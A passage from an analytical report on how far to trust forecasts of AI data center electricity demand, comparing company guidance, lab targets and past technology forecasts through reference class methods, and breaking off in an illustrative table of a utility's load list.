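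Each company also controls the spending it projects, so exceeding a budget shows that managers changed their minds, perhaps because customers wanted more computing, rivals were spending more, or chips and memory cost more than expected. If equipment prices rise by 10%, a company that spends 20% more than planned gets only about 9% more equipment. Spending above guidance is therefore weaker evidence that power demand will exceed forecasts than it first appears.

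Guidance for 2026 implies much faster growth. At the start of the year, the three companies planned to spend about $505 billion, 73% more than in 2025, including $115 billion to $135 billion by Meta. They will report their totals in early 2027.

### Nvidia's forecasts

Nvidia gives investors a revenue forecast for the next quarter, usually a midpoint plus or minus 2%. Its revenue exceeded the top of that range in each of the four quarters to January 2026, and its total revenue for those quarters was 4% above the sum of the midpoints. One would expect small, regular overshoots like these if Nvidia deliberately set its forecasts slightly low.

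In May 2023, at the start of the AI boom, Nvidia forecast revenue of $11 billion for the quarter to July, when analysts had expected about $7.2 billion. Actual revenue was $13.5 billion. Nvidia's forecast was too low even though the company had the most to gain from a high number. The analysts had less to gain, but they couldn't see customers' orders as Nvidia could, and their estimate was too low by almost half.

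Orders predict revenue less well when customers suddenly stop buying. In May 2022, about two months before the end of its July quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for that quarter. Actual revenue was $6.7 billion, 83% of the forecast, because demand for its gaming chips collapsed.

Nvidia's long-range projections are much harder to check. In March 2022 it told investors that its market opportunity was $1 trillion, including $300 billion for chips and systems and $300 billion for cars. It gave no date, and a market opportunity is the most that a whole market might be worth, so no result could prove the figure wrong. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue was about $194 billion from data centers and about $2.3 billion from cars. In August 2025 the company projected that the world would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, which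 nobody can check until about 2030.

Short-range guidance has therefore done much better than long-range claims. The threat of lawsuits may help a little, but guidance also covers a shorter period, and companies either control the result or can foresee most of it. Isolating the effect of legal liability would require comparing listed and private companies that forecast the same thing over the same period, and the private labs publish too few short-range forecasts for that.

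### Power targets

In January 2025 OpenAI, the software investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the investment fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI later described it as a commitment to 10 GW. By September 2025 the partners had planned nearly 7 GW of sites, and OpenAI said the project was ahead of schedule, by which it meant securing sites and contracts, not operating data centers.

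OpenAI's operating capacity from all suppliers was about 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. If all 10 GW of Stargate were added to this by early 2029, the total would be about 12 GW. That would require capacity to grow about 1.85-fold a year, well below the tripling in each of the previous two years, so the target is plausible on growth rates alone. But growth rates usually fall as totals rise, because adding 5 GW takes several sites as large as any ever built, while 0.4 GW takes only one site. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 GW.

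That site also shows that the cost per gigawatt can vary widely. It cost about $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt, while Stargate's two targets imply $50 billion per gigawatt. At the lower price, $500 billion would pay for nearly 16 GW. Amazon's own chips are probably cheaper than the ones OpenAI buys, which could explain much of the difference. An estimate of gigawatts based on a spending plan can therefore easily be off by half, even if the company carries out the plan.

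OpenAI's commitments then grew far beyond Stargate. In autumn 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about 30 GW and $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. Spread evenly, the first figure is $175 billion a year and the second is about $120 billion. But OpenAI would probably spend more in the later years of an eight-year plan, so the two figures could describe nearly the same plan. Even so, they show why a utility shouldn't treat the largest number a lab has announced as a load forecast.

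Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028, and that training a single leading model would take 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. The paper argued for faster permits and grid connections, which Anthropic needs, so the company had a reason to estimate high.

Anthropic's 50 GW figure still looks reasonable given what has happened since. The AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 22 GW in the United States, if companies have installed them all. Reaching 50 GW by the end of 2028 would take another 28 GW, or 9.3 GW a year. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected much more data center demand than that in a year, and not all of it went to AI. Chip makers could supply the chips sooner, so if the figure proves too high for 2028, construction and grid delays will probably be the reason. The figure also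 describes what the industry would need, so it could be right even if the industry gets only 40 GW.

### What models can do

Claims about AI capability matter for power demand because companies will pay for more computing if models become more useful. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October 2025 Google told investors that AI wrote nearly half of its code. By October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). At least at Google, Amodei was right that AI would write more of the code, but he expected it too soon.

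Forecasts from outside the labs have more often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from a 2022 tournament that included specialists in AI and other fields, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. On four questions about AI progress, the AI specialists had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The specialists had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

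The same tournament also asked about climate technology, where the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. The specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected about twice as much carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups expected far too much. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists were more optimistic about the technology they worked on, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Across all the questions scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

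People who forecast AI capabilities accurately can still misjudge demand. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts by 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI and half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for two hard tests of AI were almost exact, at 40% against an actual 40.7% in mathematics and 1.1 against 1.13 in machine learning research. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

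Some of that error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. The respondents were some of the most bullish forecasters anywhere, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay.

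The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts a panel made in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

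Panelists take the surveys seriously. In the early rounds, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each one, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). But the AGI question asks panelists when others on the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when they expect it to exist. Readers criticized this kind of wording in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised how it described the results.

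The panel's short-range forecasts suggest that it may still be underestimating AI progress. In a survey that opened on April 20, experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a person. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while the survey was still running, the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was 84% of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year.

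### Anthropic's staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the August 2026 survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now.

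The researchers also ran each person's answers through an economic model. The public's median answers implied that the US economy would grow 5.4% in 2030, while the staff's implied 17.1%, a rate last reached during the Second World War. If the staff are right, today's forecasts of power demand are probably too low, so it matters why they expect much faster growth than the public does.

One possible reason is that Anthropic's staff know more about AI. They use it more heavily than almost anyone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the AI agents that staff worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Sacher and colleagues report that among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Staff may also have seen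 models that the company hasn't released.

Many of them also own shares that will be worth far more if AI transforms the economy. The experiment with wheat prices showed that a much smaller reward can bias a sincere prediction. People who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to apply to an AI company, so some of the gap could have existed before anyone was hired or given shares.

The survey measures only the total gap of 52 percentage points, not how much of it comes from knowledge, stake or selection. If knowledge explains 40 of those points, a reader should move most of the way toward the staff's view, but only a little if it explains 10.

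Agreement about current abilities suggests that the staff don't exaggerate everything about AI, but it doesn't settle the question, because people find it harder to be wishful about a product they can try today than about 2030. A better test would be to survey people who use AI agents just as heavily at companies that own no AI lab. Another would be to ask Anthropic's staff for dated predictions about the next six months and score them. The Nobel question is hard to score unless someone first decides which discoveries count.

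In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI research, even though AI wrote most of its code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's account is informative because it appears to go against the company's interest, since investors would have preferred to hear that AI was accelerating the work.

DeepMind had mixed incentives, however. A lab also benefits if regulators believe its AI isn't building itself. And DeepMind credited its newest model's unusually strong results partly to more compute, which supports the case for Google's spending. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report is therefore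 modest evidence against a sudden jump in research speed, but it doesn't suggest that Google will need less computing.

### Falling cost per result

AI companies could be right about how useful AI becomes and still need less power than they expect, if each result takes much less computing. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill.

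Whether this raises or lowers total demand depends on how many more results people buy when the price falls. Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand. If it is *e*, a 13-fold fall in price multiplies the number of results by 13^*e* and total spending by 13^(*e* − 1):

| Elasticity | Results bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 times as many | Falls 40% |
| 1.0 | 13 times as many | Unchanged |
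| 1.2 | 22 times as many | Rises 67% |

A small change in elasticity therefore determines whether demand falls by almost half or rises by two thirds. As the price of AI drops, a company that uses it to read a fixed number of invoices will spend less, but one that could only afford to have AI check its most important code may start checking all of it several times.

Spending has risen so far. If prices fell 13-fold in 2025 while the three labs' revenue grew 4.8-fold, customers bought about 62 times as many results at constant quality. That would imply an elasticity of about 1.6, but the true response to price is probably smaller, because models also gained abilities that customers wanted and many customers kept paying for the best model instead of saving money with an older one.

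Energy per result may also fall less than the price. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that AI companies briefly charge a premium until competition removes it, which would lower the price without saving electricity. If the price fell 13-fold, energy per result fell only fivefold, and customers bought 13 times as many results, spending would stay the same but electricity use would rise 2.6-fold.

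While chips are scarce, companies are likely to use efficiency gains to serve more customers with the data centers they already have. Those gains could reduce the need for power later, once companies have enough chips and customers find new uses more slowly than prices fall.

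## Which past forecasts AI demand should be compared with

Forecasts about new technologies have been both far too high and far too low. In 1999 two writers projected that computers and the internet would use half of US electricity within a decade, but the actual share was probably about a twentieth. In 2009 the IEA projected that the world would have 244 GW of solar power in 2030, but it had almost six times that by the end of 2023. Readers will therefore cut today's AI demand forecasts heavily if they compare AI with the internet, but raise them if they compare it with solar power.

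### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a way to make such comparisons systematically. It grew out of a 1979 argument by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They held that people planning a project think about its details and neglect how similar projects turned out, which makes them too optimistic. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a group of finished projects that resemble the new one. This group is the reference class.
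2. Work out how far each project's result was from its forecast.
3. Adjust the new forecast by the typical error, or by more if a miss would be costly.

Flyvbjerg, the planning researcher who compared road and rail forecasts, turned the method into "uplifts", percentages that planners add to a cost estimate. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes an early use on a tram line in Edinburgh. According to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), he found that rail planners need to add 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to have a 90% chance. A line that engineers estimate will cost $1 billion should therefore have a budget of $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion, depending on how much risk the government will accept.

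Demand forecasts usually need a downward adjustment instead. Toll roads averaged 77% of their forecast traffic in the first year, but a lender that wanted a 90% chance of traffic meeting its estimate could count on only about 44% of the forecast. This assumes the errors, which had a standard deviation of 0.26, are normally distributed (0.77 − 1.28 × 0.26 = 0.44).

### Whether the method improved later forecasts

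The UK government made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large UK transport projects approved after that date. They went over budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% for 50 public projects from the previous two decades.

That comparison makes the method look more effective than it was, because the earlier projects were public projects of many kinds, while nine in ten of the later ones were roads. Park also compared the UK projects with 68 US transport projects from the same years, whose planners hadn't used the method. The US projects went over budget by only 7.7% on average, so much of the UK's improvement may have had other causes.

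The US comparison still favors the method. US planners set budgets meant to be enough for 70% of projects, but only 53% stayed within them. UK planners aimed for 50% and achieved 62%. When Park adjusted the UK budgets to the US standard, the UK projects came in 4.7% under budget on average, about 12 percentage points better than the US ones. The difference was less clear for road projects alone (*p* = 0.09).

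Individual UK estimates were still unreliable, with final costs ranging from 58% below budget to 176% above it. Adding an uplift can make a group of forecasts right on average without making any single project much more predictable.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favorable results, with some exceptions. Transport planners in Iceland had little reason to adopt it because their estimates were already fairly accurate. It didn't improve the cost estimate on a large Danish project, and the researcher who followed the project blamed the estimators' competing interests. Among 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed, the method would have stopped some that lost money but also some that paid off. Discounting demand forecasts carries the same risk, because a utility could reject a plant that customers would have used.

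Sponsors can also exploit the method by submitting a lower estimate if they know that the government will add 40%. Similarly, a developer can double a request that it expects the utility to halve.

### The reference class problem

Choosing the class is the first and hardest step of the method, because every project belongs to many classes, and each may have a different record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

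Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions, not only those that define probability as a frequency, such as the share of past projects that went over budget. In his view, a probability always depends on how one describes the case. That explains why different classes give different answers, but someone who has to act must still choose a description.

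A data center that a technology company plans to build in Texas can be compared with three kinds of past forecasts. It is a request for power, and Texas data centers drew half of the power they had requested. It is also a large construction project, like a toll road, and toll roads carried 77% of the forecast traffic. Finally, it is a technology company's investment, and three large technology companies spent 20% more in 2025 than they had forecast. We can't calculate which of these comparisons to use.

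### The internet's share of US electricity

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated in Forbes that the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that all digital equipment used 13%. They called it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within the next decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces their article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming".

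Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association. The association was a coal industry group with an interest in showing that the country would need more coal plants.

The estimate rested on assumptions that anyone with a power meter could check. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and that people were online for 12 hours a week. They put the result at about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, but their own figures give less:

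1 kilowatt × 12 hours × 52 weeks = 624 kilowatt-hours

Energy researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. At that power, the same hours of use would consume 94 kilowatt-hours. They also said the article's count of PCs in businesses was double the actual number.

*Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) reports that correcting Mills's assumptions reduced his estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, which would put it near 1% of US electricity. Koomey and his colleagues found that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3%, not 13%. National statistics also contradicted Mills, because electricity sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1% a year since then, even as the internet spread.

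The US Environmental Protection Agency paid for Koomey's rebuttal. It had a stake too, because it ran a program to promote efficient computers, but other people could repeat the measurements.

The high numbers still spread, and the journalist Robert Bryce found the 8% figure in reports by investment banks and natural gas companies and in a campaign speech by George W. Bush. The brokerage Raymond James counted about 160 GW of gas plants that companies had announced for 1999 to 2003, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Expert forecasts need for 146000 MW in capacity*. Shrinking reserve margins and high summer prices also gave developers reasons to build, so the internet claim can't explain all of those plans.

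Data centers used about 2% of US electricity by 2010, according to figures that NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials, presented beside Huber and Mills's 1999 forecast. That forecast also covered PCs, networks and chip factories. If those used another 3%, the total was about 5%, or a tenth of the forecast.

Most of this failure came from misjudging how much electricity was being used at the time. Huber and Mills started with a figure four times too high, so their forecast would have been far off even if they had predicted the growth rate correctly. Forecasters of AI demand have a much better starting point. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from equipment shipments and the power each type of equipment draws, that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity.

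The growth now appears in electricity statistics too, but only in some places. In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (2026), Koomey showed that AEP Ohio was the only one of four Ohio utilities with significant recent growth, and said that many states had none. His hosts benefit from low forecasts, but he used data on past demand.

### Internet traffic and surplus fiber

In the late 1990s, executives and officials often repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. One source of the claim was UUNET, which sold internet capacity and benefited if customers and investors expected a shortage. As late as September 2000, its chief operating officer said usage had doubled every three months for the past five years.

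Traffic had been doubling about once a year. Odlyzko estimates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that US internet backbones, the main long-distance links, carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 40,000 to 70,000 in December 2001. Traffic therefore grew about 17-fold in four years, whereas doubling every three months would have meant 65,536-fold growth.

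The claim had once been nearly true. From the end of 1994 to the end of 1996, internet traffic grew about 90-fold, or almost tenfold a year. People kept repeating the rate after growth had slowed, the same mistake utilities made in 1973. Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, points out in *what happened instead of measurement* that six years of doubling every 90 days would multiply traffic 16 million times, more than the world's users could have generated. It adds that the true figures took five years to emerge because providers wouldn't release their data.

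Odlyzko was a researcher at AT&T, a UUNET competitor, when he first challenged the claim, but UUNET's own figures supported him. In a May 2000 presentation, UUNET's chief scientist said growth had been a consistent tenfold a year, while his slides showed the company's US network growing sevenfold.

Forecasters made another mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to all long-distance communications. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for only about 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Suppose total bandwidth then was 100 and each part kept growing at its 1997 rate for four years:

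- internet, doubling every year: 10 × 2^4 = 160
- private data lines, growing 40% a year: 45 × 1.4^4 = 173
- voice calls, growing 10% a year: 45 × 1.1^4 = 66

The total is 399, or fourfold growth, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth. The same arithmetic applies to electricity. Data centers use about 6% of US electricity, so their use can double while total use rises by only 6%.

Over those four years, telecom companies increased their long-distance fiber fivefold, only slightly more than demand grew. Most of the surplus came from new equipment that let each fiber carry about 100 times as much data. Together, the two multiplied potential capacity about 500-fold.

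AI could face a surplus like the one in fiber if better software lets existing chips do far more work. But the comparison is weakened by cloud companies' reports that customers want more computing than they can supply, whereas unused fiber could sit in the ground for years without anyone noticing. Telecom companies could also upgrade fiber they had already laid, while an AI company would have to buy new chips to get most hardware improvements.

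### Data centers from 2007 to 2018

US data centers roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that these data centers had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and could use more than 100 TWh by 2011. The agency did not sell electricity, but a high forecast strengthened the case for its efficiency programs.

Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, after minimal growth since about 2010. The 2% share that NASEO cites for 2010 implies about 75 TWh. Actual use was therefore roughly 60% to 75% of the forecast.

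Masanet and colleagues concluded in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that the world's data centers used about 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, while the computing they did grew about 6.5-fold. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* contrasts this with earlier extrapolations that showed energy use rising rapidly.

Not everyone agrees that data center energy use was flat. Mytton (2025), in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, describes a review of 258 estimates that found only two research groups with credible global models, one of them Masanet's. Their figures for 2020 were 196 TWh and 400 TWh, according to *How much energy do data centers use?* They differ by roughly a factor of two for a recent year, so the groups can't be very precise about the trend.

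Efficiency kept up with the growth in computing partly because companies moved their servers from their own buildings to large cloud data centers, which had better cooling and left fewer servers idle. Some of these savings can happen only once. If cooling and other overhead doubles a site's electricity use, cutting that overhead to 10% of what the servers use saves 45% of the total. Eliminating the rest would save only 9% of the remaining electricity use.

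Chips also improved, and Koomey and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of computing doubled about every 2.6 years after 2000, or 31% a year. Computing that grows 6.5-fold in eight years grows 26% a year, so gains of that size were enough to hold energy use nearly flat.

AI's efficiency is improving at about the same rate as in the 2010s, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. To keep the electricity needed by new chips steady, computing per watt would have to grow just as fast, far faster than it did in the 2010s.

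Koomey and colleagues think the industry could focus on efficiency again, as it did after 2005. That may slow the growth in AI's electricity use, but a repeat of the flat years would probably also require companies to buy far fewer chips than they do now.

Anyone who expected use to stay flat after 2016 would also have been wrong. US data centers used 60 TWh that year and 176 TWh in 2023. Servers with specialized AI chips had become common enough by 2017 to push up total use. The industry's history is therefore a reason to doubt high forecasts if the comparison starts in 2007, but low ones if it starts in 2016.

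### Solar power

Forecasts of solar power were repeatedly too low. In 2009, the IEA projected that the world's solar capacity would rise from 23 GW to 244 GW by 2030. Capacity passed 244 GW in 2016 and reached about 1,419 GW in 2023. Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, forecast 921 GW for 2030, which was also too low but much closer.

Forecasters kept expecting yearly solar installations to level off, but installations kept growing. The IEA's main scenario assumed that governments would mostly keep their existing policies, but many expanded their support for solar power. Panels also became much cheaper as factories made more of them, and lower prices attracted more buyers. A commercial stake is an unlikely explanation for the IEA's low forecasts, because it sold neither solar panels nor competing products.

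AI resembles solar power in that its growth is already measurable and its costs are falling quickly. Independent analysts have also underestimated technology companies' spending several times in a row, as they did solar growth. But cheaper solar panels lead people to install more capacity, which is the quantity being forecast, whereas cheaper AI can either raise or lower power demand.

Greenpeace's success is weak evidence that advocates forecast well, for the same reason as Lovins's accurate forecast of US energy use in 2000.

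### What AI shares with these cases

No past case resembles AI in every way that matters:

| Case | Growth already visible | Who paid | Limits on building | Efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet power, 1999 | No, growth in electricity use was slowing | Households and businesses | Few | PCs used far less power than claimed |
| Internet traffic, late 1990s | Yes, but far slower than claimed | Telecom companies that relied on investors | Few | About 100 times as much data per fiber in four years |
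| Data centers, 2007 to 2018 | Yes at first, then very little | Many companies, then increasingly cloud providers | Few | Kept up with growth in computing |
| Solar power after 2009 | Yes | Many buyers, often with subsidies | Factories expanded quickly | Lower costs raised sales |
| AI | Yes, data center use rose 17% in 2025 | A few rich companies, increasingly with outside money | Grid connections, memory and power equipment | Fast, but slower than growth in chips |

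AI differs from the earlier cases most in how much waits for transformers and grid connections limit building. Data centers open late as a result, so forecasts for a particular year are more likely to be too high. A surplus like the one in fiber is also less likely, because companies can't build far ahead of demand.

AI's buyers are harder to judge. Companies such as Google and Microsoft can survive a bad investment that would have bankrupted a telecom startup, which makes their plans more credible. But there are so few of them that if two or three cut their plans, demand could fall everywhere at once.

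### How the ratio changes with the comparison

The realization ratio varies widely across the recorded cases. The last column below applies each growth ratio to the utilities' forecast of 90 GW of data center growth by 2030.

| Past case | Ratio for totals | Ratio for growth | 90 GW would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western utilities' energy forecasts after 2003 | 0.93 | about 0 | about 0 GW |
| US data centers, forecast in 2007 for 2011 | 0.6 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.36 | 0 to 32 GW |
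| Computers and the internet, forecast in 1999 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 GW |
| Internet traffic, one year ahead | 0.13 | 0.07 | 6 GW |
| Texas data centers compared with their requests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45 GW |
| Toll roads, first year | 0.77 | 0.77 | 69 GW |
| US utilities' peak demand, forecast in 2022 for 2025 | 1.01 | 1.4 | about 125 GW |
| Three technology companies' spending in 2025 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 150 GW |
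| Solar power, forecast in 2009 for 2030 (actual from 2023) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 570 GW |

The two ratios are the same for toll roads and Texas data centers because a new road or site starts from zero. For internet traffic, the forecast is the claimed 16-fold growth in a year, while traffic actually doubled.

Ratios for totals can give absurd results when applied to a well-measured industry. The 1999 internet ratio of 0.1 would reduce the IEA's forecast for 2030 from 950 TWh to 95 TWh, a fifth of what the world's data centers used in 2025. Any ratio below 0.51 would imply that data centers will use less electricity in 2030 than in 2025. That is possible, but a forecaster would need a better reason to expect it than past exaggeration of how much power PCs used.

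### Fixing the rule before seeing the answer

Someone who has already seen these ratios can justify almost any discount by choosing the right comparison. A critic of gas plants will choose the internet, and a chip maker solar power. The best protection is to define what counts as a comparable case before calculating any ratio, and then to use every case that fits.

Three features are good candidates, because each has affected accuracy elsewhere:

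- who made the forecast, and what they stood to gain
- how many years ahead it looked
- how much money buyers had committed at the time

Forecasts about similar technologies are less comparable than they seem. Huber and Mills's 1999 forecast was about computers, as AI forecasts are, but they were commentators with no customers' plans to work from. The utilities' 90 GW figure comes largely from requests by developers who want to build specific sites. Those requests may be inflated, but for different reasons from those that misled Huber and Mills.

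Under this rule, the 90 GW figure should be compared with forecasts that utilities or project promoters made several years ahead, before most buyers had committed much money. That excludes the two internet cases, the government forecasts of data centers and solar power, and companies' one-year spending plans. The western utilities after 2003, the 2022 utility filings, the Texas requests and the toll roads all fit at least partly.

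Those four still imply anything from no growth to about 125 GW. A stricter rule might accept only requests for power from data centers, which would leave only Texas, with its ratio of 0.50. But that ratio comes from a small group of sites that mostly predate the AI boom and were due much sooner than 2030.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe this tradeoff in other fields. In one study of 52 projects, forecasts became more accurate when researchers matched cases on more features, but less reliable because fewer cases remained. Three features with three levels each give 27 possible combinations, and the table above has only nine cases.

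When a technology is completely new, forecasters have to compare it with a broader class of projects. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power plant, so one group of researchers proposed comparing fusion with other projects that are similarly new and complex. Forecasters might likewise compare gigawatt-scale data centers with the first large liquefied gas terminals or chip factories, rather than with earlier data centers a tenth of the size.

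A skeptic can fairly object that this rule only moves the judgment to an earlier stage, because someone had to decide that commitment matters more than efficiency gains. A rule that required rapid efficiency gains instead would have included the internet and the flat years of data center use, and the discount would have been much larger. A rule that required measured growth and falling costs would have included solar power. People also have to decide whether a case fits, such as whether a refundable deposit counts as a commitment. An analyst who knows the history well can guess which choices will produce a high ratio.

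The available cases are also a biased sample. People remember the 1999 coal article and the fiber surplus because the errors were so large, and those who warn against high forecasts have good reason to keep retelling them. In *New report out today* (2026), Koomey says that a tendency to overestimate the energy use of information technology has been well documented for decades. He has spent much of that time documenting it and worked on several of the measurements behind these cases, so although his measurements may all be right, they aren't independent surveys of how technology forecasts turn out. A complete list, such as every forecast that utilities filed in a given year, would be a better source than a set of well-known errors.

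These objections limit what a rule can do, but a published rule still lets critics see which choices produced the result and test others. Someone with no stake in the forecast can set the rule, and an analyst can report the ratio under two or three reasonable versions. The choice of class matters little if the versions give similar ratios. If one gives 0.5 and another gives 1.4, readers should know that before a regulator relies on either to approve a plant.

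*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. ERCOT has hundreds of requests, so it can try different ways of grouping them and check which grouping best predicts the sites that open. National AI demand in 2030 is a single case, so forecasters can't test their choice of comparison this way.

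## How large a discount to apply

Past forecasts suggest a wide range of ratios for correcting today's. One way to narrow the range is to ask who loses money if a forecast is wrong. A developer that has signed a contract or started construction is more likely to follow through than one that has only filed a form, so it makes sense to sort projects by how committed their developers are before discounting the forecasts.

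### The procedure

1. Identify the quantity and the date. A "1 GW data center" may mean 1 GW of chips, a 1 GW grid connection or a 1 GW peak, and the date may be 2028 or whenever the campus is full.
2. Sort the capacity by commitment: a public statement, a request to a utility, a signed contract, a site under construction, or a site already drawing power.
3. Find out what the publisher has already taken off.
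4. Multiply the capacity at each stage by a realization ratio for that stage, leaving out any correction the publisher has made.
5. Combine the result with an estimate that rests on different evidence, such as chip sales.
6. Report a range.

Regulators increasingly sort requests by commitment too. In *Chairman Rosner's Letter to the RTOs/ISOs on Large Load Forecasting*, the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission suggested judging large loads by their contracts, deposits and control of a site, much as grid operators already judge proposed power plants. Navarro and Knoll (2026), in *Large Load Tariffs and Load Forecasting*, advise state regulators to set a minimum level of commitment for projects to count fully in a utility's main forecast. Projects below that level would count only in part, or only in alternative scenarios.

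Navarro and Knoll also recommend taking details from the contracts. A contract's schedule for increasing power shows when the load should arrive, and its minimum bill suggests a low case. However, a minimum bill guarantees only payment, so a data center that has to pay for 80% of its capacity may still draw 50%.

The discount should depend on how far a project has advanced. Of the 30 GW requested from AEP Ohio, about 13 GW reached engineering studies, according to EPSA, and 5.6 GW reached signed contracts. Contracts therefore covered about 19% of the requested capacity and 43% of the capacity that reached a study. One utility's figures are only a rough guide to others.

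### Illustrative example: one utility's list

Suppose a utility lists 12,500 MW of data center capacity. Some is already running, and developers have promised the rest in equal amounts each year from 2027 to 2030. The chances and delays below are assumptions.

| Stage | Capacity | Chance of opening | Share of power drawn | Expected load | Delay | Load at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
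| Drawing power | 500 MW | 100% | 60% | 300 MW | None | 300 MW |
| Under construction | 1,000 MW | 90% | 60% | 540 MW | 6 months | 473 MW |
| Signed contract | 2,000 MW | 75% | 60% | 900 MW | 1 year | 675 MW |
| Request | 6,000 MW | 15% | 60% | 540 MW | 2 years | 270 MW |
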